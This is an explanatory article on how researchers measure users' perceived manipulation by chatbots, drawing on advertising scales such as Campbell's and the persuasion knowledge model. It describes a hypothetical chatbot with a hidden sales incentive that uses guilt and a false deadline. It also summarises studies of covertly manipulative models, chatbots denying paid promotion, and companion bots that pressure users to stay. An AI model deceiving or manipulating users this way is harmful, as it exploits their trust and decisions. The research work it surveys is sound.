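# Questionnaires that measure how manipulated users feel by chatbots

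## What does a rating of perceived manipulation measure?

Perceived manipulative intent is a person's judgement that someone is trying to influence them by unfair or improper means, whether or not that judgement is correct. Chatbot researchers often measure it by having users read a few statements about a chatbot after a conversation and mark how far they agree with each. Many of the statements come from advertising research, where people who had just seen an advertisement responded to similar ones in Campbell's 1995 scale of inferred manipulative intent. Researchers turn each user's answers into a score and compare scores between chatbots, or between versions of the same chatbot. They also use the word "manipulation" for two other things they measure, which are easy to confuse with this rating.

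### One conversation, three measurements

Suppose Dana asks a chatbot whether to repair a nine-year-old car for $900 or replace it. The chatbot answers that most parents would never forgive themselves if the old airbags failed, and falsely adds that dealers' discounts end on Sunday. When Dana mentions that the car passed its inspection in spring, the chatbot replies that inspections miss a lot and offers to find a dealer nearby. Dana does not know that the company behind the chatbot has instructed it to steer people towards new cars. The chatbot has a hidden incentive, which is a goal given to an agent that the agent does not disclose to the user.

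A reader with a codebook could mark the comment about parents as an appeal to guilt and the Sunday deadline as false urgency. These marks are transcript codes, which are labels or scores that someone outside the conversation, or an automated judge, gives to its text. The features marked this way are manipulative cues. Dana gave a 2 out of 7 to the statement that the chatbot tried to influence her unfairly. She found it a little pushy but thought it cared about her children. Her rating of the statement "I should replace my car this year" rose from 40 out of 100 before the conversation to 65 afterwards, a belief shift of 25 points.

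The codes describe what the chatbot did, the rating reflects what Dana thinks it was trying to do, and the belief shift measures how her opinion changed. Cues, a high rating and a belief shift can each occur without the other two. If Dana had skimmed past the guilt and the deadline, stayed at 40 and given the chatbot a 1, the coder would still have found both cues. If the chatbot had only compared an accurate repair bill with the price of a new car, the coder would have found no cues, but Dana might still have rated it a 6 because she had read that morning about dealers who pay for recommendations, and kept her opinion. Accurate crash-test figures could also have moved her from 40 to 65 without any cues in the text or any suspicion from her.

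*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the largest study to separate manipulative acts from their effects. It reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. Some participants talked to a model that was instructed to use manipulative cues towards a covert goal, others talked to a model that had the covert goal but no such instruction, and a comparison group read information cards. The researchers counted the cues in the model's messages, and separately measured what participants believed and whether they would commit money to their choice. How often the model used cues did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. The researchers called their outcome "persuasive efficacy" and avoided the word "manipulative" because an honest argument can change a belief just as a dishonest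 one can.

Other experiments also ask users for their own judgement. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants sought practical advice from an agent with or without a hidden incentive. They rated a belief on a slider and evaluated their conversational partner, while human annotators checked in a sample of conversations whether the agent had pursued its assigned aim. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that shows users an agent's manipulative tactics, gave both of its groups the same manipulative agent. This design assumes that users' perception of an agent can change even when the agent does not.

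### Manipulation and legitimate persuasion

Writers on manipulation usually distinguish it from rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion, as Akbulut and colleagues define it, has open goals and relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, so it succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Coercion forcibly restricts a person's choices.

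Many definitions also treat concealment as typical of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an influential version by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Other philosophers think the motive is what is hidden. Dana can see that the chatbot favours a new car without knowing why. On either view, she may have nothing to report if the manipulation fully succeeds, so a rating of 1 could come from an honest chatbot or from a manipulative one that hid its influence well.

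However, manipulation does not always involve concealment. The same entry lists nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which people commonly call manipulation and which are hard to miss. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the tactic nor the aim. Some philosophers therefore count influence as manipulative if it involves either trickery or pressure. People usually feel pressure when it is applied to them, but trickery works best when they do not notice it. A questionnaire might therefore give a clumsy, nagging chatbot a high score and a skillfully deceptive one a low score, even if every user answered honestly.

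Asking about intent is also awkward when the persuader is software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests variations of a website and keeps those that increase some behaviour. It could end up with features we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them deliberately, but philosophers disagree about whether to call them manipulative when an algorithm selected them. Dana might notice the appeal to guilt, dislike it, and still reject a statement about the chatbot's intentions because she doubts that a program has any.

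### The persuasion knowledge model

Dana's existing beliefs about persuaders partly determine whether she hears a tactic or friendly advice. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) criticized theories of persuasion for ignoring such beliefs, and proposed an account of how people develop them and use them to cope with persuasion attempts.

The model has an agent, who tries to persuade, and a target, who responds. The agent was typically a marketer for Friestad and Wright, but here it is the chatbot or the company behind it. The target draws on three kinds of knowledge. Dana's topic knowledge covers cars, repair bills and airbags. Her agent knowledge is what she believes about this chatbot and the firm that runs it. Her persuasion knowledge is what she believes about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to respond to them, for example that sellers like to set deadlines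 and that it helps to sleep on a decision. She might resist the persuasion, or she might take the tip about discounts, check it, and ignore the rest.

Nielsen, Bellger and Siems explain in *The Washing Knowledge Model* that the "persuasion attempt" in this model is the target's interpretation of what the agent is doing, and the message is only the part that the target can observe. A rating of manipulation measures that interpretation, so it depends on Dana as well as on the chatbot. Two users could read the same transcript and rate it differently while both using the scale correctly. Nielsen and colleagues also cite Campbell and Kirmani (2000), who found that customers use their persuasion knowledge less when a seller's motives are hidden and the conversation is mentally demanding. Both conditions are met when a chatbot with a hidden incentive gives advice on a complicated purchase.

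Friestad and Wright call it a "change of meaning" when a target comes to see an act as a tactic. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* gives the example of a restaurant whose hygiene grade does not appear on a review site. One reader thinks the missing grade is a glitch, while another, who has thought about why a restaurant might leave it out, thinks the restaurant is hiding it.

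In *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004) produced such a change with a single line of text. They asked marketing students how likely they were to floss, or to eat fatty food, in the coming week. Some students saw the question alone, and others saw it with a small tag naming a sponsor. The sponsor was either a professional body, such as the American Dental Association, or a trade group with an obvious interest, such as an invented association of dental manufacturers. A week later, 205 of the 232 students reported what they had done. A separate group of 69 had rated how much each version seemed like an attempt to persuade.

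| What the students saw | Perceived persuasive intent (1–7) | Times flossed | Times ate fatty food |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question about this behaviour | – | 6.41 | 4.33 |
| Question alone | 2.43 | 10.00 | 1.95 |
| Question with professional sponsor | 3.20 | 8.30 | 2.85 |
| Question with self-interested sponsor | 5.89 | 1.75 | 3.74 |

The bare question raised reported flossing by more than half, though hardly anyone saw it as persuasion. When the sponsor's interest was plain, the same question reduced reported flossing and no longer had a statistically significant effect on fatty food. The behaviour is self-reported, and because different students supplied the ratings, the table cannot show whether the people who saw through the question were the ones who flossed less. Still, the version that looked least like persuasion did the most to increase flossing and cut fatty food, so anyone who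 expected versions with more perceived intent to promote healthy habits better would have ranked the three in exactly the wrong order.

Questionnaires may also miss some coping. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* cites evidence that people can use persuasion knowledge to resist automatically and unconsciously, and users can hardly report a defence they don't know they used.

### Seeing persuasion and objecting to it

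If the chatbot carried a car dealer's logo, Dana would recognise a sales pitch but might think it perfectly fair. Recognising an attempt to persuade is different from judging it unfair, and the model includes both. *The influence of advertising on compulsive buying* summarises Friestad and Wright's account as covering beliefs about what the tactics are, how well they work and whether they are appropriate. Isaac and Grayson's *Beyond Skepticism* reports four studies in which people's use of persuasion knowledge could even increase the persuader's credibility, whereas most earlier research had linked it to scepticism.

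Researchers have not always separated noticing persuasion from objecting to it. The two statements that Williams and colleagues used concern only whether the question aimed to change behaviour and whether it was obviously an attempt to persuade. A student could agree strongly with both and see nothing wrong. By contrast, Kirmani and Zhu (2007), in *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, measured persuasion knowledge partly by how deceptive people found an advertisement, which is a criticism of it. Two papers can therefore both report a rise in persuasion knowledge when they measured quite different things. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 participants, used separate questions for perceived manipulation and persuasion knowledge, so readers can see whether people who noticed persuasion also minded it.

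### From answers to a measurement

Most of these questionnaires use an agreement scale, commonly from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). On some statements, a high number means little suspicion. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* asks whether users trust that their conversational partner had good intentions. To average such an answer with others on a seven-point scale, researchers subtract it from 8, so a 2 becomes a 6.

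The midpoint of a scale does not mark where fair persuasion becomes unfair. In a pretest, Kirmani and Zhu asked people how far a claim about a camera reflected an attempt to persuade by unfair or manipulative means. The claim averaged 5.33 when the camera's maker had done the study behind it, and 4.30, still above the midpoint of 4, when the source was the independent magazine *Consumer Reports*. An average of 4.3 for a chatbot would therefore be hard to interpret without a second chatbot, or a second version, to compare it with.

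Perceived manipulative intent is what psychologists call a latent construct, something they can't observe directly and instead infer from answers to several related questions. *Can I Influence You?*, for example, measures how persuasive people find a message by averaging its scores for effectiveness, quality and capability. Scores of 6, 5 and 4 average 5, but so do 7, 7 and 1, which is a reason to look at the individual scores as well as the average.

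Reliability is how far a measurement is free of random error. For a questionnaire, researchers usually estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which rises when people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others. If *k* items have an average correlation of *r* with one another, and their answers vary about equally, then

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Williams and colleagues' two items have an alpha of .82, which implies a correlation of about .69 between them. The three persuasion-knowledge items in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* have an alpha of .86 and an average correlation of about .67. The second alpha is higher because the scale has an extra item.

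The equivalent for transcript codes is agreement between coders, corrected for chance. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 messages as manipulative and agree on 90 of the 100. If they had each picked their 10 messages at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or .44. Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction and can handle more than two coders.

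A reliable scale can still measure the wrong thing. If some users dislike chatbots and mark every statement accordingly, Cronbach's alpha will be high, but the scale will be measuring dislike instead of perceived manipulation. Researchers therefore look for convergent validity, which is evidence that two different methods meant to measure the same thing give related results.

In a study by Kirmani and Zhu, ratings of deceptiveness and counts of suspicious thoughts were high in the same groups of students. They asked half of 129 students to think about their duties and half about their hopes, then showed each student a blatant, an ambiguous or a fairly innocent version of a camera advertisement. The students rated how deceptive the advertisement was and wrote down their thoughts, and coders counted the suspicious ones. For the ambiguous version, students who had thought about duties gave an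 average deceptiveness rating of 4.03 and wrote an average of 1.00 suspicious thoughts, compared with 3.16 and 0.17 for those who had thought about hopes. Both sets of students were high on both measures for the blatant version and low on both for the innocent one. Each combination of prompt and advertisement had only about twenty students.

That is a fairly easy test, since both measures started from the same students' reactions. The coders read what the students had written and did not judge the advertisement. Comparing Dana's rating with a transcript code is harder, because the code comes from someone who never took part in the conversation. If the two disagree, the rating may be a poor measure, or it may accurately record a perception that differs from what the agent did. A researcher who wanted a quicker substitute for reading transcripts would have to count the disagreement as a failure,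 but it could be the most interesting result in the study for a researcher who wanted to know how the conversation seemed to Dana.

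## Which questionnaires did advertising research supply?

Advertisers need people's attention, but some ways of getting it make people suspicious. In a 1991 Stanford doctoral dissertation, *Perceived manipulative intent*, Campbell treated that suspicion as a potential risk to advertising. Campbell's 1995 paper, *When Attention-Getting Advertising Tactics Elicit Consumer Inferences of Manipulative Intent*, supplied the Inferences of Manipulative Intent (IMI) scale to measure it. Other researchers have since shortened the scale or asked about related things, such as how good people think they are at spotting sales tricks.

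### Campbell's theory

*Differences in Persuasion Knowledge and Persuasion* (Jansen, 2021) quotes Campbell's definition of inferences of manipulative intent. Consumers make this inference when they conclude that an advertiser is trying to persuade them "by inappropriate, unfair, or manipulative means", not when they merely recognise a sales pitch.

Campbell studied two tactics that television advertisers use to get attention. In delayed sponsor identification, a commercial doesn't name the company until near the end. A borrowed interest appeal uses something people already care about, such as a baby or a puppy, to draw them to an unrelated product. Kirmani and Zhu cite Campbell's work as evidence that such tactics can make a firm seem manipulative and so lower people's opinion of its brand.

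Suppose Dana from the previous section watches a thirty-second commercial about a couple bringing their newborn home from hospital, and a car dealer's name appears only in the last three seconds. Campbell's theory concerns what each side seems to put into the exchange and get out of it. Dana has put in half a minute and some emotion, and she may have enjoyed the film, learned something about child seats, or got nothing. The dealer has paid for the film and gained a viewer who might have left the room if the name had come first. Dana is more likely to infer manipulative intent if it seems that the dealer gained a lot and she lost out.

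In Campbell's theory, whether a tactic seems manipulative depends partly on what the viewer gets from the ad. If the film had explained how to fit a child seat, Dana might have forgiven it for naming the dealer late. A codebook that counts every delayed sponsor as a manipulative cue would mark the film either way, so the theory gives a reason to expect ratings and transcript codes to differ.

### Scoring Dana's answers

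In *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*, Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues (2020) averaged answers to the scale's six items, each rated from 1 to 7, and quoted one: "The advertiser tried to manipulate the audience in ways that I did not like." The table below paraphrases all six, with invented answers from Dana. A high number is a favourable judgement on four of the items, so the researcher subtracts each of her answers to those four from 8.

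| Item, in paraphrase | Dana's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The way the advertisement tries to persuade people is acceptable | 2 | 6 (reversed) |
| The advertiser tried to manipulate the audience in ways I disliked | 6 | 6 |
| I was annoyed because the advertiser seemed to be trying to control the audience improperly | 5 | 5 |
| I didn't mind the advertisement, which was persuasive without too much manipulation | 3 | 5 (reversed) |
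| What the advertisement said and showed was fair | 6 | 2 (reversed) |
| The advertisement was unfair (1) to fair (7) | 4 | 4 (reversed) |
| **Average** | | **4.67** |

Dana gave the commercial a 6 for fairness of content because she thinks it showed nothing false, but she resents how it got her attention. Her average of 4.67 doesn't show this difference, since a viewer who found the content misleading but didn't mind the approach could have the same average.

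The mix of favourable and unfavourable statements gives some protection against people who agree with everything. Someone who marked 7 six times would get an average of 3, not 7. But the item about annoyance combines a feeling with a reason for it, so a viewer who noticed an attempt at control and was amused by it has no obvious answer. The item about "too much" manipulation seems to imply that some amount is tolerable. The scale also measures objection more than detection, so a viewer who spots every trick in a commercial and minds none of them should get a low score.

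Jansen used the scale in Dutch and Vietnamese for a bachelor's thesis and found a Cronbach's alpha of .88. By the formula in the previous section, that implies an average correlation of .55 between the six items. People who object in one way therefore tend to object in the others, but many viewers could, like Dana, object in only some of them.

Jansen also scored the scale in the opposite direction, so a high number means little suspicion. Dana would get 3.33 in the thesis and 4.67 in the study by Daiku and colleagues. The ordinary orange juice advertisement in Jansen's study averaged 5.37, which would be 2.63 if high numbers meant more suspicion. Readers who compare averages from different papers need to check the direction of scoring.

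### Different scores for the same advertisement

Daiku and colleagues wanted to know why warnings so often fail to protect people from scams. They first gave 162 people in Japan a questionnaire about psychological phenomena that was supposedly unrelated to the rest of the study. For half of them, it included a made-up "black background effect", claiming that white letters on a black background make people gullible and that con artists exploit this. Everyone then read an advertisement for an invented brand of bottled water, printed in white letters on a black background. The researchers asked some people to read it carefully and gave the others arithmetic problems to solve while they read.

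| Average inferred manipulative intent (1–7) | Read carefully | Read while doing arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Warned about white-on-black text | 5.01 | 4.47 |
| Not warned | 4.20 | 4.35 |

The warning raised the average by 0.81 points among careful readers but made no statistically significant difference among distracted readers. Everyone saw the same advertisement, and the tactic that alarmed the warned readers does not work, so their higher scores came from a belief about advertisers that they had acquired a few minutes earlier.

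The warning also had to come to mind while people were reading. Differences in how much they said they had thought about the questionnaire while reading statistically explained why the careful readers gave higher ratings. How accurately people recalled the warning afterwards did not predict their ratings (correlations for three memory tests ranged from −.16 to .05).

Suspicion can also spread from an unrelated subject. In a second study by Kirmani and Zhu, 82 students saw the ambiguous version of the earlier camera advertisement, which compared the camera favorably with an unnamed "leading brand". Half had first read a newspaper article about a chief executive who falsified company accounts, and the others had read about a new Volkswagen. Then, as in the first study, some thought about their hopes and others about their duties. Finally, they rated how far the camera claim used inappropriate,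 unfair or manipulative means to persuade.

Students who thought about their hopes gave an average rating of 3.30 if they had read about the Volkswagen and 4.50 if they had read about the fraud, although the fraud article had nothing to do with cameras or advertising. Students who thought about their duties gave averages of 4.57 after the Volkswagen article and 4.29 after the fraud article, so they seem to have been on their guard already.

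Kirmani and Zhu checked whether the groups differed in how much they disliked manipulation. They asked how much it offends people when a company persuades by such means, and found no significant differences between the groups. The fraud article seems to have affected how readily students saw manipulation but not how much they minded it.

Ratings may also differ between countries for reasons that are hard to identify. Jansen showed orange juice advertisements to 115 Dutch and 115 Vietnamese participants. Some versions suggested that supplies were limited (scarcity), and some invited people to return a favour (reciprocity). With scores reversed so that higher numbers mean more suspicion, scarcity averaged 3.28 and reciprocity 3.26, compared with 2.63 for an advertisement with neither tactic, so the scale was sensitive to the tactics. But the scarcity version averaged 3.82 among Vietnamese participants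 and 2.75 among Dutch participants, a larger gap than between any two kinds of advertisement.

Vietnamese participants may have found the advertisements more manipulative or used the seven-point scale differently. The translations may also not have matched, although bilingual experts checked them. The size of the gap is uncertain because Jansen recruited through social media and dropped some cases to even out the groups. When comparing two persuaders, it would still be better to randomly assign people from the same population to each.

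### Whether the inference reduces persuasion

Campbell expected attention-getting tactics to harm the advertiser because viewers would infer manipulative intent and therefore like the brand less. Psychologists call an intermediate step like this inference a mediator. To test for one, researchers check whether the tactic's effect on the outcome shrinks when they control for the intermediate step.

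Kirmani and Zhu's second study is an example of such a test. After the car article, students who thought about hopes rated the camera brand 3.55 out of 7 on average, while those who thought about duties rated it 2.03, a gap of 1.52 points. After the fraud article, the averages were 2.42 and 2.46, a gap of −0.04, so the fraud article reduced the gap by 1.56 points. When the researchers added students' ratings of manipulative intent to the analysis, this effect fell to 1.06 points. Perceived manipulation could therefore account for about a third of the effect. Ratings of how deceptive the advertisement was could account for about 40%.

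The analysis can't show whether the students saw the claim as manipulative before they formed their opinion of the brand, though, because they rated its manipulative intent after they rated the brand. Some may have decided they disliked the camera and then judged its advertisement more harshly. To separate these possibilities, a researcher would have to change only the perception of manipulation, which is hard.

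Daiku and colleagues' results fit Campbell's account. Careful readers who had been warned gave the highest ratings of manipulative intent and were the least interested in buying the water, averaging 2.33 out of 7, compared with 3.26 for careful readers who had not been warned. Jansen likewise reports that people in both countries who inferred more manipulation were less persuaded.

But there are exceptions. Jansen describes a 2013 study by Aguirre-Rodriguez that compared two ways to make a coupon seem scarce. One advertisement emphasized popular demand, saying that over 500,000 people had already responded. The other emphasized limited supply, saying that only 500 households in each zip code could claim a coupon. People who saw the appeal to popular demand were more inclined to buy, even though they inferred more manipulative intent. The coupon's apparent popularity may have been persuasive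 enough to outweigh their irritation. A high rating for manipulative intent is therefore poor evidence that an attempt at influence failed.

Guilt appeals may depend more heavily on their manipulative intent going unnoticed. *Enhancing or Disrupting Guilt* (Cotte, Coulter and Moore, 2005) applied Campbell's idea to these appeals. A credible advertisement that was not openly manipulative made people feel guilty. People who inferred manipulative intent did not, and they thought worse of the advertisement and its sponsor. The people who would report manipulation on a questionnaire therefore tended not to be the ones who felt guilty.

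### Shorter versions

Six statements about one advertisement can feel repetitive, and researchers who also want to measure attitudes, moods and intentions often use fewer. Kirmani and Zhu use a single question that turns Campbell's definition into a rating. The question still covers impropriety, but the answer doesn't show whether someone objects to the content or the method. Researchers also can't calculate Cronbach's alpha for a single item.

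*Beyond Standard Defaults*, a study of preselected options for buying environmentally friendly products, used four items for what it calls "inference of manipulative intent". The researchers adapted them from an advertising questionnaire. Participants rated whether the way the purchase options were set up

- was intended to influence their choice,
- was intended to manipulate their behaviour,
- was designed to achieve its own goals instead of helping them decide well, and
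- was unusual.

These items have an alpha of .92, which implies an average correlation of about .74, higher than among the six items in Jansen's study. However, none of them is about unfairness. A shopper who knows that a preselected option is meant to influence choices could strongly agree with the first statement and still approve of the arrangement. It is also unclear why an unusual arrangement should count as manipulative. The statement about goals is more useful because it covers a conflict of interest that Campbell's items leave out. Someone who suspected a hidden incentive could report it there.

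*Beyond Standard Defaults* and Jansen's thesis thus use nearly the same name for measures with different content. A default option could score higher on the four items than an advertisement does on Campbell's six simply because statements about influence are easier to agree with than statements about unfairness.

Other short measures leave out manipulation. *Affective cues in busy minds*, a study of emojis in advertising, based two questions about selling intent on persuasion knowledge research. One was how far the emojis in an American Express advertisement were intended to encourage people to open a credit card account. As with the two statements that Williams and colleagues used, people can agree without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

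### Measures of a person's general beliefs

Campbell's scale measures a state, a reaction to one particular advertisement. Researchers also measure traits, the beliefs or abilities that people bring with them. In 2001, Bearden, Hardesty and Rose published a questionnaire on consumer self-confidence that includes six statements about "persuasion knowledge". People indicate how well each statement describes them. The statements cover abilities such as telling when an offer has strings attached, seeing through sales gimmicks, and knowing when a marketer is pressuring them to buy.

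These statements measure confidence. A fraud investigator and someone who has fallen for several pyramid schemes could both claim to recognise an offer that is too good to be true. Daiku and colleagues used similar statements for nearly the opposite purpose, to measure how vulnerable people feel. They asked whether people can tell when an advertisement exaggerates, reversed the scores, and averaged them with answers to statements such as "I am easily deceived by a tempting deal."

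Obermiller and Spangenberg's 1998 scale also measures a trait, but the trait is scepticism toward advertising in general. PsyToolkit's version for online surveys includes the statements that advertising is generally truthful and that it aims to inform the consumer. It highlights negative words such as "not" so that people don't miss them. Obermiller and Spangenberg had included negatively worded statements to stop people from agreeing out of habit, though they found that doing so made no difference in their samples. High scores originally meant less scepticism, so Daiku and colleagues reversed the scoring to avoid confusion.

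A trait measure may help explain why two people disagree about the same advertisement. *A closer investigation of dispositional persuasion knowledge of sponsored content* (2024), for example, looked for subgroups of people whose general knowledge of sponsored content differs. A trait measure can't show whether one advertisement is more manipulative than another, because people could complete it before seeing either.

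The most detailed trait measure is the Persuasion Knowledge Scales of Sponsored Content, published in 2018. Sponsored content is material that a company pays to place in something else, such as a drink that a character holds in a television programme. The developers tested 76 items on 614 people and kept 47. These items cover nine components, six about what people know about sponsored content and three about what they think of it.

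Many of the knowledge items have correct answers. For example, people rate possible reasons for showing a brand in a video game, and those who agree with the correct ones, such as selling products, get a high score. Other items cover who pays, what tactics brands use, and whether the game would cost more without the sponsor. One set covers whether seeing brands influences the respondent, and another covers whether it influences other people. The opinion items use pairs of words, such as dishonest and honest, inappropriate and appropriate, or irritating and pleasant.

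To measure whether people recognised advertising, the developers showed them three short examples from television programmes, video games or blogs. 92% correctly said that an example without a brand contained no advertising, 82% recognised a prominent brand placement, and only 62% recognised a subtle one. An earlier version of the measure had asked people whether they had ever seen advertising within the medium. 77% said yes, but only 43% described sponsored content correctly when asked for details, and many described ordinary commercials. The developers suspected that people had misunderstood the question, so they dropped it.

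The examples also had a drawback, because people scored higher when they saw them again. When 293 people returned five weeks later, their average recognition score had risen from 2.34 to 2.60 out of 3. The first round of questions had probably taught some of them what to look for. Most of the other components were more stable.

Researchers can make these general items specific by asking about a particular brand in a particular blog rather than about brands in blogs. The answers then describe a state, and their average could differ between two blogs.

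### Threats to freedom

Health researchers have approached manipulation by studying reactance, the psychological term for the motivation to restore a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. A campaign against drinking can be honest, well supported and in the audience's interest, and still make people want to do the opposite. Dillard and Shen tested forceful and milder messages about flossing and alcohol in *On the Nature of Reactance and Its Role in Persuasive Health Communication* (2005).

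The measure of perceived threat to freedom has four statements, which say that the message threatened the reader's freedom to choose, tried to make the decision for them, tried to manipulate them, and tried to pressure them. Only one of the four mentions manipulation, and the others are about pressure.

The other statements affect what the score can detect. A public health poster that orders people to floss could score high on all four without any trickery or selfish motive. A friendly advertisement built on an invented statistic might score close to 1, because it applies no pressure. Campbell's items would at least let a reader who doubted the statistic call the advertisement unfair.

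Researchers sometimes ask related questions alongside a measure of manipulative intent. *Beyond Standard Defaults* added four items about feeling compelled, adapted from work on pop-up advertisements. Separate scores can show when a shopper thinks a website was meant to steer their choice but doesn't feel compelled.

### Choosing among the questionnaires

The table compares what people judge in each measure, whether their answers describe a reaction or a general tendency, and whether the items mention unfairness or impropriety.

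| Questionnaire | What people judge | State or trait | Does it ask about unfairness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell's scale, six items | An advertisement and the advertiser | State | Yes |
| Kirmani and Zhu's single question | A claim in an advertisement | State | Yes |
| *Beyond Standard Defaults*, four items | How a choice is set up | State | No, but it asks about manipulation and self-serving goals |
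| *Affective cues in busy minds*, two items | The purpose of emojis in an advertisement | State | No |
| Bearden, Hardesty and Rose's persuasion knowledge items | Oneself | Trait | No |
| Obermiller and Spangenberg's scepticism scale | Advertising in general | Trait | No, mainly truthfulness and usefulness |
| Sponsored-content scales, knowledge components | Sponsored content and its effects on oneself and others | Trait, unless reworded | No |
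| Sponsored-content scales, opinion components | The practice of sponsored content | Trait, unless reworded | Yes, through honesty and appropriateness |
| Dillard and Shen's threat to freedom scale | A message | State | No, but one item asks about manipulation |

Campbell's scale and Kirmani and Zhu's question come closest to measuring perceived manipulative intent, because both ask whether a particular attempt at persuasion was improper. Campbell's scale is better for finding out what people objected to. Kirmani and Zhu's single question is easier to fit into a long survey, and respondents can report manipulation without having felt annoyed.

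No questionnaire in the table asks people to point to the words that bothered them. Dana's score of 4.67 could reflect the baby, the music or how late the dealer's name appeared. Some students in Kirmani and Zhu's study did identify the problem when they wrote down their thoughts, such as the unnamed "leading brand".

### What "persuasion knowledge" has meant

Friestad and Wright's model gave researchers a broad concept but no official questionnaire. No standard measure of persuasion knowledge emerged in the two decades after it appeared, and researchers mostly wrote or modified their own questions for each situation. Reasonably well-tested scales existed for people's general knowledge of persuasion, but measures of their reactions to particular messages varied more.

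*This is Advertising! Effects of Disclosing Television Brand Placement on Adolescents* divides persuasion knowledge into two parts. "Conceptual persuasion knowledge" covers whether a television item about a shoe brand was advertising, and whether its makers wanted viewers to like the brand, buy the shoes or be influenced. "Attitudinal persuasion knowledge" covers whether the item was honest, trustworthy, convincing and credible. An adolescent who recognised the advertising and considered it honest would score high on the conceptual part and low on the attitudinal one.

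*Strengthening Children's Advertising Defenses* makes a similar division for children, under the name "advertising literacy". The children answered questions about a Nutella commercial on a scale from 1 ("no, certainly not") to 4 ("yes, certainly"). They averaged 3.39 when asked if the commercial was on television to make them buy Nutella, and 2.92 when asked if it was there to make them like it. A question about whether the commercial was fair is in the part on scepticism, next to questions about lying and telling the truth, so fairness here seems to mean mainly truthfulness. Dana, however, thought her commercial was truthful and still objected to its methods.

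The knowledge and opinion parts of the sponsored-content scales mostly don't belong together. People who were more sceptical of advertising in general also had more critical opinions of sponsored content, with correlations of .44 to .48. The developers had expected sceptical people to know more as well, but scepticism had small negative correlations, between −.13 and −.18, with most of the knowledge components. The knowledge components also did not form a single dimension, so the developers advised researchers to score them separately.

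Isaac and Grayson's surveys suggest why knowing about persuasion tactics need not make people sceptical. The researchers asked more than 400 consumers about 20 advertising and sales tactics, according to Kellogg Insight's *How to make ads that even savvy customers trust*. Some consumers rated each tactic on six good and six bad traits, and others picked the word that best described it. Consumers trusted some of the tactics, so a questionnaire that measures persuasion knowledge by distrust would give a low score to someone who recognised and trusted one of them.

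The variety of measures makes the combined evidence hard to interpret. Eisend and Tarrahi's meta-analysis, *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), reports that in most studies persuasion knowledge led people to defend themselves more and to judge marketers' actions less favourably. But the findings vary considerably. Some of the variation is probably real, since people cope with a free sample differently from a misleading price. Some may arise because the questionnaires measure different things. Recognising an advertisement need not make people like the brand less, whereas finding it dishonest usually would.

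Some questionnaire items can produce the expected result by themselves. In *This is Advertising!*, adolescents who found the television item unconvincing received a higher score for attitudinal persuasion knowledge. If a researcher then found that people with higher scores were harder to persuade, the finding would be partly circular, because the score already includes whether the message convinced them. An advertisement that nobody believed could make its audience appear unusually knowledgeable. Dropping the word "convincing" would remove the most obvious overlap, but people may also call an advertisement dishonest because it didn't persuade them.

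## How are the questions reworded for chatbots, and what does rewording change?

An advertiser usually shows many people the same message, whereas a chatbot talks to one person at a time and adapts to their replies. Researchers who adapt an item from an advertising questionnaire therefore have to decide whom users should judge, and for what behavior. Small changes in wording can produce quite different scores for the same conversation.

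### Converting an item

One item in Campbell's scale reads, "The advertiser tried to manipulate the audience in ways that I did not like." If a researcher wanted to use it after Dana's conversation about her car, "the audience" would have to become "me", because nobody else was there. Even this changes the question. People can think that a commercial manipulates other viewers while feeling immune to it themselves, but to agree with the reworded item, Dana would have to say that someone had tried to manipulate her.

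The researcher could also drop the ending, "in ways that I did not like", but the item would then measure whether users noticed manipulation more than whether they objected to it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* used the statement "My conversation partner tried to manipulate me", which has no such ending.

The researcher still has to choose who is judged, whether the item mentions intent, how much of the conversation it covers, and whether it includes the word "manipulate". The table gives four possible versions with invented answers from Dana.

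| Version | Dana's answer (1–7) | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot tried to manipulate me | 2 | It was pushy, but it seemed to care about her children |
| The company used the chatbot to manipulate me | 4 | She wonders who pays for it |
| The message about my children was manipulative | 5 | On its own, the remark looks like a guilt trip |
| The chatbot tried to influence my decision | 6 | It obviously preferred a new car |

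### The chatbot, the company or the advertiser

People often don't know who is responsible for what a chatbot writes. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), participants used a chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers. One asked whether it was a "spokesbot" for a brand it kept mentioning, and another complained that it had lied about being paid to advertise. Participants were unsure whether the product mentions came from paid sponsorship or from the model's training data. A user who rates "the chatbot" as highly manipulative could therefore be angry at the software, its developer or the brand.

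Companion apps add a character that users may judge as they would a person. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied messages meant to stop people from leaving a chat. After one experiment, participants on Reddit called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive", and some compared it to former partners. A user could find the character manipulative in this way without thinking about the company that designed it.

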